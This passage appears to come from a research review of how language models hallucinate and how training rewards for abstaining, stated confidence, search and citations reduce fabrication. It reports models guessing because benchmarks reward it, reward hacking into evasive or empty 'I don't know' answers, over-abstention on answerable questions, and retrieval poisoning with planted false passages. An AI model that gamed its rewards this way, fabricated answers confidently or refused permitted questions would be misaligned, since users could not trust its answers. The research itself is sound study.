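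Producing a correct birthday is harder than judging whether one is correct, so a model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will produce false ones when it writes. Davidson and colleagues' models similarly learned to judge a cure before they could name it. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but nothing in a person's name reveals their birthday.

For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate from the share of training statements whose fact appears only once. They build on an estimate, going back to Alan Turing, that if 20% of the items in a sample have appeared only once, the next item has about a 20% chance of being new. So if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday is stated only once, the model will not have seen about 20% of the birthdays that come up next. A calibrated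 model will still give dates for these people about as often as the training text would, and nearly all the dates will be wrong.

The exact bound subtracts *δ* and two corrections from that share. For birthdays, the first correction is 2/364, or about 0.5 percentage points. The second is (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of training statements. With 100 million birthday statements, the second correction is 1.5 points, so a perfectly calibrated model gets at least about 18% of birthdays wrong. With a million, the minimum falls below 8%. With 10,000, the second correction is larger than the 20% share, so the theorem sets no minimum error rate.

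The bound fits obscure beetles and archived letters better than court precedents. In the version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty with books and articles. These usually get several mentions online, so few should appear only once, yet invented references are among the best-known fabrications. The researchers suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store a list of titles. The same difficulty probably applies to court decisions, since later decisions cite them.

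The theorem also applies only to models that have been trained just to predict text. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would be a poor predictor of text. Later training therefore has to make a model say "I don't know" more often than people do in the text it learned from.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist partly because of how developers score their models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for anything else, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. The researchers examined ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can score an unhelpful but honest answer lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations.

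They propose penalising wrong answers. Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a threshold that the examiner chooses. A model with a probability *p* of being right can expect this score if it answers:

*p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)*

Multiplying by (1 − *t*) gives *p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* − *t*, so answering beats abstaining only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. At 80% confidence, the expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should answer. At 70%, it is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should abstain. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for *t* = 0.75 as 2, an error that the *Nature* version corrects.) Ordinary right-or-wrong scoring sets *t* = 0, so a model should always guess.

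The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how long the answer takes to check. If a right answer saves someone an hour and a wrong one wastes eight hours of a specialist's time, the penalty should be 8, and the model should answer only when it is more than 89% sure. If a one-minute lookup would expose the error, the penalty is 1/60 and the threshold is below 2%. A model could then guess freely about the names of software packages, provided somebody looks them up, but only rarely about beetles.

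Since no single penalty for a wrong answer suits every use, Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the penalty in the question. In February 2026 they tried this with four then leading models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, on the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark. They also tested a safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. For GPT-5, the safeguard cut wrong answers from about 44% of the questions to 14%, while right answers fell from 49% to 42%. The safeguard lowered all four models' accuracy but improved their scores under a stated penalty of 1.

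Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero when the stated penalty was 3 or 9, so they would have done better to abstain on every question. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. A model that overestimates its chance of being right will still answer too often, even when it is told the penalty for an error.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, argues that even more accurate models will need training to say they don't know, because some questions have no answer and accuracy will therefore never reach 100%. Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess either, since a right-or-wrong score still rewards a guess when the search fails, as it usually has when a model invents an archive reference.

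A harder objection, which Kalai and colleagues concede, is that people rarely state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask a chatbot something. A model that abstains properly on a test with stated scoring rules may still guess when somebody simply asks about a beetle. Sorting answers into right, wrong and abstaining also leaves out answers such as "probably the 1930s", which may be the most useful ones. Kalai and colleagues show that benchmarks reward guessing, but not how much of the guessing benchmarks cause. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored lower on SimpleQA than the older o4-mini, so developers evidently care about more than accuracy on such tests.

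### How often models guess

GPT-5-mini ranks below o4-mini on SimpleQA when scored by correct answers, but above it when scored by errors. Kalai and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly, got 20.8% wrong and declined 63.2%, while o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly, got 76.8% wrong and declined 2.6%.

| Measure | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 21% | 77% |
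| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 57% | 79% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 25% | 97% |

The testing company Artificial Analysis calls the measure in the last row the hallucination rate and uses it for its factual knowledge test, AA-Omniscience. It measures how often a model guesses instead of abstaining when it doesn't produce the right answer. The website Live in the Future lists rates of 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 86% for GPT-5.5. It gives all three an accuracy of about 57%, so by these figures the models knew about the same amount but guessed at different rates.

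A hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, not among all questions. A model that answered 95% of questions correctly and 86% of the rest wrongly would be wrong on only about 4% of all questions, while one that answered 40% correctly and 36% of the rest wrongly would be wrong on about 22%. Live in the Future mistakenly treats the rate as a share of all questions when it divides GPT-5.5's hallucination rate of 86% by its accuracy of 57% and concludes that the model gives about 1.5 confident wrong answers for every right one. By the site's own figures, the model was wrong on 86% of the remaining 43% of questions, which is about 37% of the total, or 0.65 wrong answers for every right one.

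A model can lower its hallucination rate by abstaining too often. A model that declined every question would score 0%, and even replacing a right answer with "I don't know" lowers the rate slightly. A low rate is therefore impressive only if accuracy is also high.

The middle row of the table matters most to someone who has just received an answer, because it gives the chance that the answer is wrong. GPT-5-mini declined to answer most of the questions, yet more than half of the answers it gave were wrong. Its users get far fewer false claims than o4-mini's users, but they still have to check every answer.

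### Rewards for abstaining

Earlier methods such as R-Tuning picked out questions that a model could not answer and trained it to copy the answer "I don't know", which often made it overcautious. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning instead. The model writes several answers to each question, and a second model compares them with a reference answer. A right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. Training then makes answers that score above the average for their question more likely, and the others less likely.

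If eight attempts at a question produce one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, the average reward is −0.5. Training then strongly encourages the right answer, mildly encourages the abstentions and discourages the wrong answers. With five right answers, one wrong one and two abstentions, the average is 0.5 and training discourages abstaining. Training encourages abstaining whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones. This matches the scoring rule with *t* = 0.5. An ordinary right-or-wrong reward gives wrong answers and abstentions the same score, so it does not teach a model to prefer abstaining to answering wrongly.

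Wei and colleagues trained several open models on CRAG, a collection of factual questions. The table shows results on CRAG's test questions for Llama 3.1 8B, which received retrieved documents with each question.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 49% | 44% | 8% |
| R-Tuning | 48% | 33% | 19% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| TruthRL | 57% | 19% | 24% |

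The model trained with TruthRL was 4 points less accurate than the one trained with the right-or-wrong reward, but its rate of wrong answers was 20 points lower. On a set of difficult questions that almost none of the methods could answer, the TruthRL model abstained 84.5% of the time, while the other model got nearly all of them wrong.

Over-abstention was worse on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. Without retrieval, another model, Qwen 2.5 7B, answered 13% correctly after training with the right-or-wrong reward but only 4% after TruthRL, because it said "I don't know" to the other questions it could have answered. But its wrong answers fell from 85% to 5%, so a person who had to check every answer might still prefer the TruthRL version.

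Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, while keeping the rewards for correct and incorrect answers fixed at 1 and −1. Each setting implies a different confidence threshold for answering.

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 58% | 27% | 15% |
| 0 | 50% | 57% | 19% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 51% | 16% | 34% |

One study concludes that a reward of 0 for abstaining is best, but it judges the models by subtracting wrong answers from right ones, which assumes that one wrong answer cancels one right one. If a wrong answer cancels three right ones, the model that earned 0.5 for abstaining scores higher, with about 3 points per 100 questions against −2 for the model that earned 0. Where a specialist needs a day to check an answer, a developer should therefore accept a model that declines more questions it could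 have answered than the study recommends.

### Rewards for honest confidence

In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), the model always answers and states how likely its answer is to be right. If the stated confidence is *q*, the reward is 1 − (*q* − 1)² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 20% confidence, a right answer earns 0.36 and a wrong one loses 0.04.

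With this reward, a model scores highest on average by honestly reporting how likely its answer is to be right. If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, a model that reports 30% averages 0.09 points, while one that reports 90% averages −0.27. In general, a model that honestly reports a probability *p* averages *p*² points. This rises with *p*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

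Another common way of rewarding honest confidence, scoring it by its logarithm, lacks this second property. An honest model with a 50% chance of being right would expect about −0.19 points, but it could get 0 by giving an answer that was certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence.

The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining information from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples, so the model often lacked the information it needed. After training, it was right 62.1% of the time, compared with 63.0% for a model trained with a right-or-wrong reward. Its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 3 percentage points on average, compared with 37 for the other model.

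A stated confidence lets each user choose a threshold for accepting answers, so the user rather than the developer decides how much abstention is too much. It also suggests which answers to check first. But the model's stated confidence only moderately separated right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, it would be higher for the right answer about 69% of the time. Wei and colleagues note that even a perfectly calibrated model fabricates if it always answers, so a user who ignores a stated confidence of 10% can still end up with a fabricated answer.

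### What reasoning training does to abstention

Many recent models are trained to reason at length before answering, using reinforcement learning on problems with known solutions, usually with a right-or-wrong reward. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues at Meta, 2025) tests how this training affects abstention, using more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones, from 20 datasets. One question is how much of a drug to give a dog when the dose depends on its weight, which is not stated. The researchers also made unanswerable maths and science problems by deleting the information needed to solve them.

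On questions that called for abstention, two reasoning models, s1.1 and a version of DeepSeek R1, abstained 24% less often on average than the models they were built from. They often invented the missing information and gave a definite answer, even when their written reasoning had expressed uncertainty. Longer reasoning made them more accurate on answerable problems but generally worse at abstaining. Most of the abstentions were appropriate, so over-abstention was not the main problem.

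The study supports Kalai and colleagues' account of incentives more directly than a survey of leaderboards can. The developers of Tülu 3, an open model, saved copies of it after each stage of training, and the stage with a right-or-wrong reward reduced abstention. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models internally recognise when a problem has no solution but fail to abstain. If so, training has to teach them to act on what they can already detect.

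These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and later results are mixed. OpenAI's gpt-5-nano rejected nearly all of Münch and colleagues' invented bacteria, so a reasoning model can learn to abstain. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) found high rates of fabrication in two open reasoning models. But one of them, GPT-OSS 20B, fabricated less at a medium reasoning setting than at a low one, contrary to the earlier pattern. The amount of reasoning probably matters less than whether training ever rewarded abstaining.

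### Training questions that need no expert

TruthRL and the confidence reward both need ground truth, an accepted correct answer to score the model's output against. HotpotQA's answers come from Wikipedia, so it was practical to use 20,000 of them. If each answer took a specialist an hour, 20,000 would take about 11 working years. Computing rewards from retrieved documents avoids some of this work, but only where the documents are online.

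Unreliable ground truth can be worse than ground truth that is hard to obtain. When Wei and colleagues used a simple rule instead of a model to compare answers, the trained model abstained on about 96% of the questions and got none right. They attribute this to the rule failing to recognise partly correct answers. If a check marks good answers wrong, abstaining becomes the best strategy. Checks on plant names are prone to this error because one species may have several published names and spellings.

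Invented species names avoid this work, and PhantomBench extends the idea to 62,411 nonexistent terms and names in medicine, science, law, events and creative works. Jung and Gonen joined parts of real words and substituted the results into existing terms. For example, they combined "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". For names, they joined a common pattern to a rarer phrase, as in the conference "Methods in Intelligent Human". They then searched 2.3 trillion tokens of text and discarded any term or name that appeared there.

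Jung and Gonen asked models about invented terms. Some questions left open whether the term existed, and others assumed it did, such as by asking when it was first introduced. They used a language model to judge whether each response abstained, and counted the rest as hallucinations. Of the six small open models that they ran on the whole benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest hallucination rate, at 7%, and Gemma 3 12B had the highest, at 73%. Averaged over the six, the rate was 16% for questions about whether something exists and 33% for questions about what it means. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger commercial model, had rates of 3% and 35% on these two kinds of question when tested on a sample of the terms. A person who suspects a fabrication is therefore better off asking first whether the thing exists.

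Specialised models were not reliably better. Jung and Gonen found that SaulLM, a model trained for legal work, gave information about 90% of the invented legal terms, compared with 64% for a general model.

Automatic labels are sometimes wrong. The benchmark lists "levamisole dermatitis" as a nonexistent term, but levamisole is a real drug, and a doctor could reasonably explain the phrase as skin inflammation caused by the drug. The benchmark would count that explanation as a hallucination. Abstentions can also contain fabrications. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions and found that 23 made specific claims about related things, and 11 of those 23 included something false.

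The benchmark would be most useful if models treated invented things as they treat rare real ones, for which the truth is hard to establish. Jung and Gonen compared abstention rates across eight models, four kinds of question and two sets of concepts. Rates on invented concepts correlated at 0.76 with rates on rare ones (those with at most 15 matches in the text collection), but at only 0.32 with rates on common ones. The models also abstained in similar ways on invented and rare concepts, for example by expressing uncertainty or suggesting the term was a typo. This is fairly good evidence that invented concepts can show which models will guess about rare things. The evidence is weaker for law, because none of the real legal terms was rare enough to include.

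PhantomBench is a test, and a model trained only on invented names would learn to abstain every time. Adding questions about well-known things would prevent that, but because invented names resemble rare real ones, the model could then learn to reject anything unfamiliar, including real beetles. The models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on common ones, which is a sign of this trade-off. A reward should at least distinguish "I don't know this species" from "this species does not exist". If the beetle is real but rare, the first answer is honest, while the second is a new false claim that may take a specialist days to refute.

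### From cheap questions to expensive ones

Developers could avoid most of the work of checking answers if a model that learned to abstain on questions with easily checked answers also did so when the answers were hard to check. Wei and colleagues trained only on CRAG but tested on other datasets too. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B without retrieval, before and after training.

| Test questions | Right | Wrong |
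|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 40% → 39% | 45% → 16% |
| Natural Questions (queries to a search engine) | 44% → 44% | 49% → 31% |
| HotpotQA | 34% → 33% | 54% → 19% |
| MuSiQue | 11% → 8% | 65% → 16% |

The habit clearly carried over, though less well to Natural Questions. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, a Llama model trained with TruthRL solved slightly more problems than before and abstained on only 3%. The R-Tuning model abstained on 91% of the same problems, including most of those it could have solved. So over-abstention can carry over from one subject to another as easily as useful caution.

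Damani and colleagues' confidence reward carried over less well. On six datasets outside the model's training, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 21 percentage points, up from 3 on HotpotQA. That was still much smaller than the 46-point gap for the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward. But a user who wants only answers above 90% confidence needs the stated confidence to be accurate, and it might be least accurate in an unfamiliar specialist field.

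All these tests use questions that are easy to check, and neither study covered law, taxonomy or archives, where there are reasons to expect both success and failure. To abstain on an obscure beetle, a model only has to detect that it has little information about the genus, which is easier than judging whether a name is real. Davidson and colleagues found that some models do decline to produce scarce facts, though they will judge any statement put to them. But Bang and colleagues' models accepted invented species more readily than invented shops or events, so the familiar form of a Latin name may make it harder for a model to detect that it lacks information.

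Testing this would take far less expert work than training on specialist questions, because specialists have already reviewed the answers to the plant questions in PTTB-600, 100 of which cover long-tail facts. Researchers could give those questions to a model before and after it learned to abstain on CRAG, and score "I don't know" as 0 instead of as an error. This would show how many wrong answers the training removed and how many correct ones it lost.

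## Training a model to search and to quote its source

When a model abstains, somebody still has to find the answer. A model that searches can find it and quote the passage it relied on, so the checker only has to read that passage. In the earlier arithmetic, cutting the cost of a check from 100 to 20 made checking worthwhile even at an error rate of 5%. But this assumes that reading the passage catches as many errors as a full search. If it catches only half of them, the share of claims with undetected errors rises from 0.5% to 2.5%.

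### Quotations that a model cannot invent

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) described GopherCite, an early system of this kind from DeepMind. Software sent the user's question to Google Search and gave the results to a model with 280 billion parameters. The model wrote a claim, the title of a page and a quotation from it, separated by special symbols. Once the model began a quotation, the software allowed only words that matched the page exactly. GopherCite could still choose a misleading quotation, but it could not make one up. A rule like this would prevent many of the false quotations that courts keep finding in briefs.

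Paid raters compared pairs of answers. They marked an answer as plausible if it was a reasonable reply, and as supported if the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. The researchers used about 33,000 rated pairs to train a second model to predict these judgements. They used its score as the reward in reinforcement learning and to pick the best of up to 64 drafts. Like the raters, the second model received the quotation without the rest of the page, so a quotation taken out of context could score as well as a fair one.

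On 115 factual questions, raters found 80% of the best version's answers both plausible and supported, close to the 84% for reference answers written by people. On 121 questions that asked for an explanation, the figure was 67%. The system could also decline to answer when its best draft scored too low. When it answered only 70% of the factual questions, more than 90% of its answers were plausible and supported. Per 100 questions, declining reduced bad answers from 20 to about 7, but it also reduced good answers from 80 to about 63, so the system would have answered roughly half of the declined questions well.

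Menick and colleagues warn that a supported claim can still be false. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, raters found 59% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22% truthful and informative. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. The researchers point out that requiring a quote encourages this error. If nobody has written that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings, the model has nothing to quote for the true answer. Their other example is the claim that no US president was ever an AI researcher, which no short passage could support. The same is true of the claim that a certain beetle does not exist.

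### Search inside the answer

GopherCite searched once, using the question as the user had typed it. Newer systems, usually called search agents, write their own queries and can search again after reading the results. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained models to do this with reinforcement learning. The model reasons in writing and puts a query between two markers. Software runs the query, inserts the top three passages into the text and lets the model continue, until it gives a final answer or reaches a limit on the number of steps. Training maximises

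*average reward − β · KL*

where *KL* measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those it started with, and *β* sets the penalty for moving. The reward is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The search engine, not the model, wrote the inserted passages, so training skips them and adjusts only how the model produces its own words. Without this step, average accuracy fell from 43% to 34%.

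The table shows results for Qwen 2.5 7B, using a 2018 copy of Wikipedia as the source. PopQA questions are about single facts, many of them obscure, while MuSiQue questions require combining several facts.

| Method | PopQA | MuSiQue | Average of seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from memory | 14% | 3% | 18% |
| One search, no extra training | 39% | 6% | 30% |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 20% | 8% | 28% |
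| Search-R1 | 46% | 20% | 43% |

Most of the gain on PopQA came from having a search engine at all, while most of the gain on MuSiQue came from learning to search repeatedly. Tracing a plant name through several changes of genus is more like answering a MuSiQue question, so this training should help with it, provided the sources are online.

This is another right-or-wrong reward, so it encourages guessing, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as an answer taken from a good source. *BAPO* (2026) reports that search agents trained with reinforcement learning almost never answer "I don't know", even when the evidence is insufficient. The training made them more accurate but worse at recognising the limits of what they could work out.

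Several successors also reward citations. For models that review scientific papers, *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) compares every reference with a log of what the model retrieved and deducts 1 point from the whole answer if any reference is missing from the log. *ATTRICITE* (2026) lets a model cite only papers it has retrieved from the Semantic Scholar index. A program can enforce both rules almost instantly. They should eliminate nearly all invented references, but they don't test whether a cited paper supports the claim.

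Testing whether a source supports a statement requires another model. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a judge model rates whether the cited snippet supports the statement fully, partially or not at all. This rating makes up 60% of the citation reward, and formatting makes up the rest. In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) break a hard question into single steps and reward the model for citing a correct source for each step and linking the steps to the final answer. Their agents took fewer shortcuts and did better on several search benchmarks than agents rewarded only for the answer. A checker could use such a chain to find the weakest step and test it first.

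### Scoring long answers against retrieved documents

An exact-match reward doesn't work for a biography or a report, which may contain dozens of claims and has no single right wording. Paying people to check the claims costs about $4 per answer, according to an estimate cited by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. They used software instead. VeriScore splits an answer into claims, searches Google for each one, and has a model judge whether the results support it. The team cut the time this takes from two minutes per answer to less than five seconds, which made it practical for training. Their reward is

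*F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · W*

where *T* is the number of claims and *F* the number that the search results support. *W* is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards leaving out doubtful claims. An answer with 30 supported claims out of 40 scores 0.73, while one with 10 out of 10 scores 0.91. The second term rewards detail, and the third is there to keep the answer useful.

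The third term proved necessary. In an early experiment, the team asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details about his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The table shows averages over six benchmarks for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Terms in the reward | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model |
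|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45% | 24 | 22 | – |
| Support only | 70% | 30 | 10 | 44% |
| Support and detail | 75% | 38 | 11 | 37% |
| Support and preference | 68% | 29 | 11 | 54% |
| All three, with more weight on detail | 67% | 44 | 17 | 46% |

The reward that produced the highest share of supported claims also produced the answers the judge ranked lowest. For its main model, the team chose a reward that combined support and preference and left out the detail term. That model's answers still contain about 11 unsupported claims each. The model writes from memory, because only the scorer can use the search engine. Training halved the number of unsupported claims, but the answers include no source passages to help a reader find the rest. The team used VeriScore for both training and testing, though with different models behind it, and did not have people check the results.

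*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward. A judge model compares the whole answer with retrieved documents, and the reward is 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. After this training, the average biography written by Qwen3 8B shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly everything the model dropped was wrong or unsupported. On PopQA, the share of wrong answers fell from 71% to 27%, and the model declined to answer 55% of the questions. Its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell by less than a point, compared with 12.5 points for the same model trained on a VeriScore reward.

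"I don't know" contradicts no document, so it earns a reward of 1, the same as a correct answer. Only the penalty for moving away from the original model keeps the model from answering every question this way. When the researchers weakened that penalty, the model learned to give very short, uninformative answers.

An invented beetle usually contradicts no document either. If the retrieved pages don't mention *Bembidion tarvosense*, an answer that describes it gets the full reward. The researchers left out prompts for which they found fewer than three documents, because sparse evidence often doesn't allow a reliable check. That is sensible, but it probably removes many of the questions where fabrication is hardest to catch. VeriScore instead counts a claim as unsupported when the search finds nothing, so it penalises the invented beetle, but also a real one that nobody has written about online.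 Neither reward can distinguish these two beetles, because the retrieved documents mention neither.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) measured how much web search helps commercial models that must cite their sources. The benchmark has 950 opening questions about legal cases, scientific research, medical guidelines and programming. Most of the legal questions come from Magesh and colleagues' test of legal research tools. Another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions.

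Outside programming, a judge model takes up to five claims from each answer and opens the cited sources, including PDFs. A claim counts as hallucinated if the source doesn't exist as cited or doesn't fully support it. The judge agreed with human annotators 88% of the time on whether a source supported a claim, while the two annotators agreed with each other 93% of the time. Annotating about 120 claims took them around ten hours because they had to understand the papers first. For programming, the judge checks the whole answer for nonexistent packages and functions.

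| Field | GPT-5.2, no search | GPT-5.2, web search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 34% | 36% | 45% | 33% |
| Research | 75% | 53% | 84% | 30% |
| Medical guidelines | 74% | 49% | 86% | 29% |
| Programming | 32% | 16% | 26% | 29% |

The GPT-5.2 figures are for its reasoning mode. These rates are high partly because the standard is strict. A claim fails if the source supports only part of it or if the citation gives the wrong year. The models date from late 2025 and their developers have since replaced them, so current rates are probably lower. Search helped a lot with research and medicine, but it did not help GPT-5.2 on legal cases.

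For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report how often the reference itself was wrong. With search, this fell from 28% of claims to 6% for GPT-5.2, and from 39% to 7% for Opus 4.5. Subtracting these figures from the totals in the table gives the share of misgrounded claims, which was 47% without search and 46% with it for GPT-5.2, but fell from 45% to 23% for Opus 4.5. For both models, search removed most of the errors that a lookup would catch, but it substantially reduced the errors that take reading to find only for Opus 4.5. This fits the earlier evidence on legal research tools, where retrieval left errors that were harder to spot.

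Part of the explanation is that the models could not open PDF files from the links they found, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. Opus 4.5 cited encyclopedias more often and GPT-5.2 cited papers more often, so Opus 4.5's lower rate may partly reflect sources that were easier to read.

Errors also carry over between answers. Depending on the model, 4% to 20% of the wrong references in a first answer to a research question reappeared later in the conversation. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a newer benchmark for legal agents that use tools over many steps, includes a category for memory errors, such as forgetting or misremembering earlier turns.

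### False claims that are already online

Searching can make a model's answers worse if other people have already repeated a fabrication, as gardeners did with the poppy name *Meconopsis jiajinshanensis*. Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) tested this in *EchoSpec* with 1,114 questions and a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages. They added paraphrases of a false answer to the collection and left the passage with the right answer in place. In the four models they examined most closely, one false passage overturned 29% to 48% of the previously correct answers, and eight overturned 58% to 66%. A model with 32 billion parameters did no better than one with 7 billion, and Search-R1 did worse than the model it was built from.

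The agents mostly went wrong by stopping too early. With eight false passages in the collection, agents that still found the original passage switched to the false answer 25% to 34% of the time, compared with 70% to 85% for agents that didn't find it. The false passages filled the top of the search results, and Search-R1 made 1.9 searches per question instead of 2.5. Eight copies of the true answer reduced the number of searches just as much, so the agent was stopping at the first passage that stated an answer, whether or not it was a good source. An exact-match reward encourages this because the first such passage in a clean collection is usually right.

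Requiring exact quotations would not help, since a model can quote a gardener's post accurately. A human checker searching the web may also find the post first and stop there.

### Sources that nobody opens

Old taxonomic literature and archival letters that are not online are as hard for a searching model to consult as they are for a person. Where scans exist, an exact quotation can reproduce a scanning error. If a paper is behind a paywall, a model may be able to read only the abstract and still cite the paper for a detail that the abstract doesn't contain.

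Exact quotations help readers who can't get past a paywall. If software guarantees that the quoted words come from the source, readers don't need to open the source to confirm the quotation, only to see its context.

Quotations also help readers who could open the source but don't bother. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, people who could open three relevant paragraphs accepted far fewer wrong answers than people who could open an AI's explanation. This is a good reason to print the passage beside the claim instead of a link. However, software had picked those paragraphs for relevance. A model rewarded when raters find its quotations convincing may learn to choose convincing ones even for wrong answers, as Wen and colleagues' model did. Menick and colleagues suggest adding a second model that looks for evidence against the claim.

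### Search and abstention together

Training a model to search makes abstention more important, because it weakens the model's existing tendency to abstain. Yang and colleagues deleted the passages that contained the answer and told the models that they could abstain. Qwen 2.5 7B abstained on 47% of these questions before Search-R1's training, but on only 3% to 14% after 100 steps of it. The trained model is more accurate when the answer is available, but more likely to fabricate one when it isn't.

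Developers should therefore combine the two wherever there is no complete index, because a failed search there does not settle the question. In a separate set of short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models usually declined to answer about invented artworks and papers but tended to guess about real, little-known ones. A model trained only on invented names could therefore learn to reject them and still fabricate details about a real but obscure species.

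Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured search and abstention together in *To Answer or to Abstain* and found that a simple reward for abstaining can ruin training. They gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for abstaining. A model that had not yet learned to search then abstained on 99.9% of questions. Early in training, searching seldom leads to a right answer, while abstaining always earns 0.05 points.

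The collapse did not occur when they first trained the model on 5,000 examples of successful searching. They also made the reward for abstaining depend on how likely an earlier version of the model was to answer the question correctly. If that probability is *p*, the reward is 1 − *p*^γ, with a correction if the model is abstaining too much or too little overall. With γ = 0.2, the reward is 0.13 for a question the earlier version got right half the time, and 0.45 for one it got right 5% of the time. The table shows averages over three datasets for Qwen 2.5 7B, after the initial training on examples.

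| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 44% | 1% |
| Depends on the question (γ = 0.2) | 53% | 28% | 19% |
| 0.4 | 47% | 19% | 34% |
| 0.6 | 44% | 14% | 42% |

The researchers prefer the second row, which has the best combination of accuracy and precision (the share of answers given that are right) and gives up very few right answers. But if one wrong answer wastes as much work as three right ones save, the last row is much better, scoring about 2 points per 100 questions compared with −31 for the second row.

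Yang and colleagues trained models on collections with false passages added or the evidence deleted. A right answer earns 1 if the model has retrieved the original passage and 0.25 if it hasn't. Abstaining earns 1 if the evidence is missing and 0 if it is present, and a wrong answer loses *λ*. When the model has the evidence, it should answer if its chance of being right exceeds *λ*/(1 + *λ*), the same kind of threshold that Kalai and colleagues derived. Yang and colleagues set *λ* to 0.1, so the threshold is 9%. That is reasonable for trivia, but far too low for a name that takes a specialist a day to check.

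Raising the penalty for wrong answers may not strengthen the incentive to abstain. A common form of reinforcement learning divides the rewards for a group of attempts by their spread. Yang and colleagues prove that this cancels the effect of the penalty's size whenever none of the attempts is right. With two abstentions and six wrong answers, for example, training favours abstaining equally strongly whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.1 or 8. Yang and colleagues left out the division so that the size of the penalty would matter.

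Their training worked well against false passages. Eight false passages overturned 29% of Qwen 2.5 7B's right answers after training, compared with 59% before. The training did less for abstention. Qwen abstained on 38% of questions when the evidence was missing and on 28% when it was present, a gap of 10 points, while untrained models had gaps of 5 to 10 points. Llama 3.1 8B did much better, with rates of 53% and 25%, a gap of 28 points, but that result comes from a single training run.

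Yang and colleagues also tested the agent that Zhang, Fan and colleagues had trained to abstain, and it never abstained when the evidence was missing. The two teams used different tests, and whether the agent abstains may depend on the prompt. Both teams used small models and short questions about Wikipedia, and nobody appears to have repeated the measurements in law, taxonomy or archives.

How a model abstains also matters in those fields. If it says only "I don't know", an archivist still has all 40 boxes to open. A list of the catalogues and spellings it tried would save some of that work, but neither team's reward gives extra credit for one.

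## Training that penalises errors people find hard to catch

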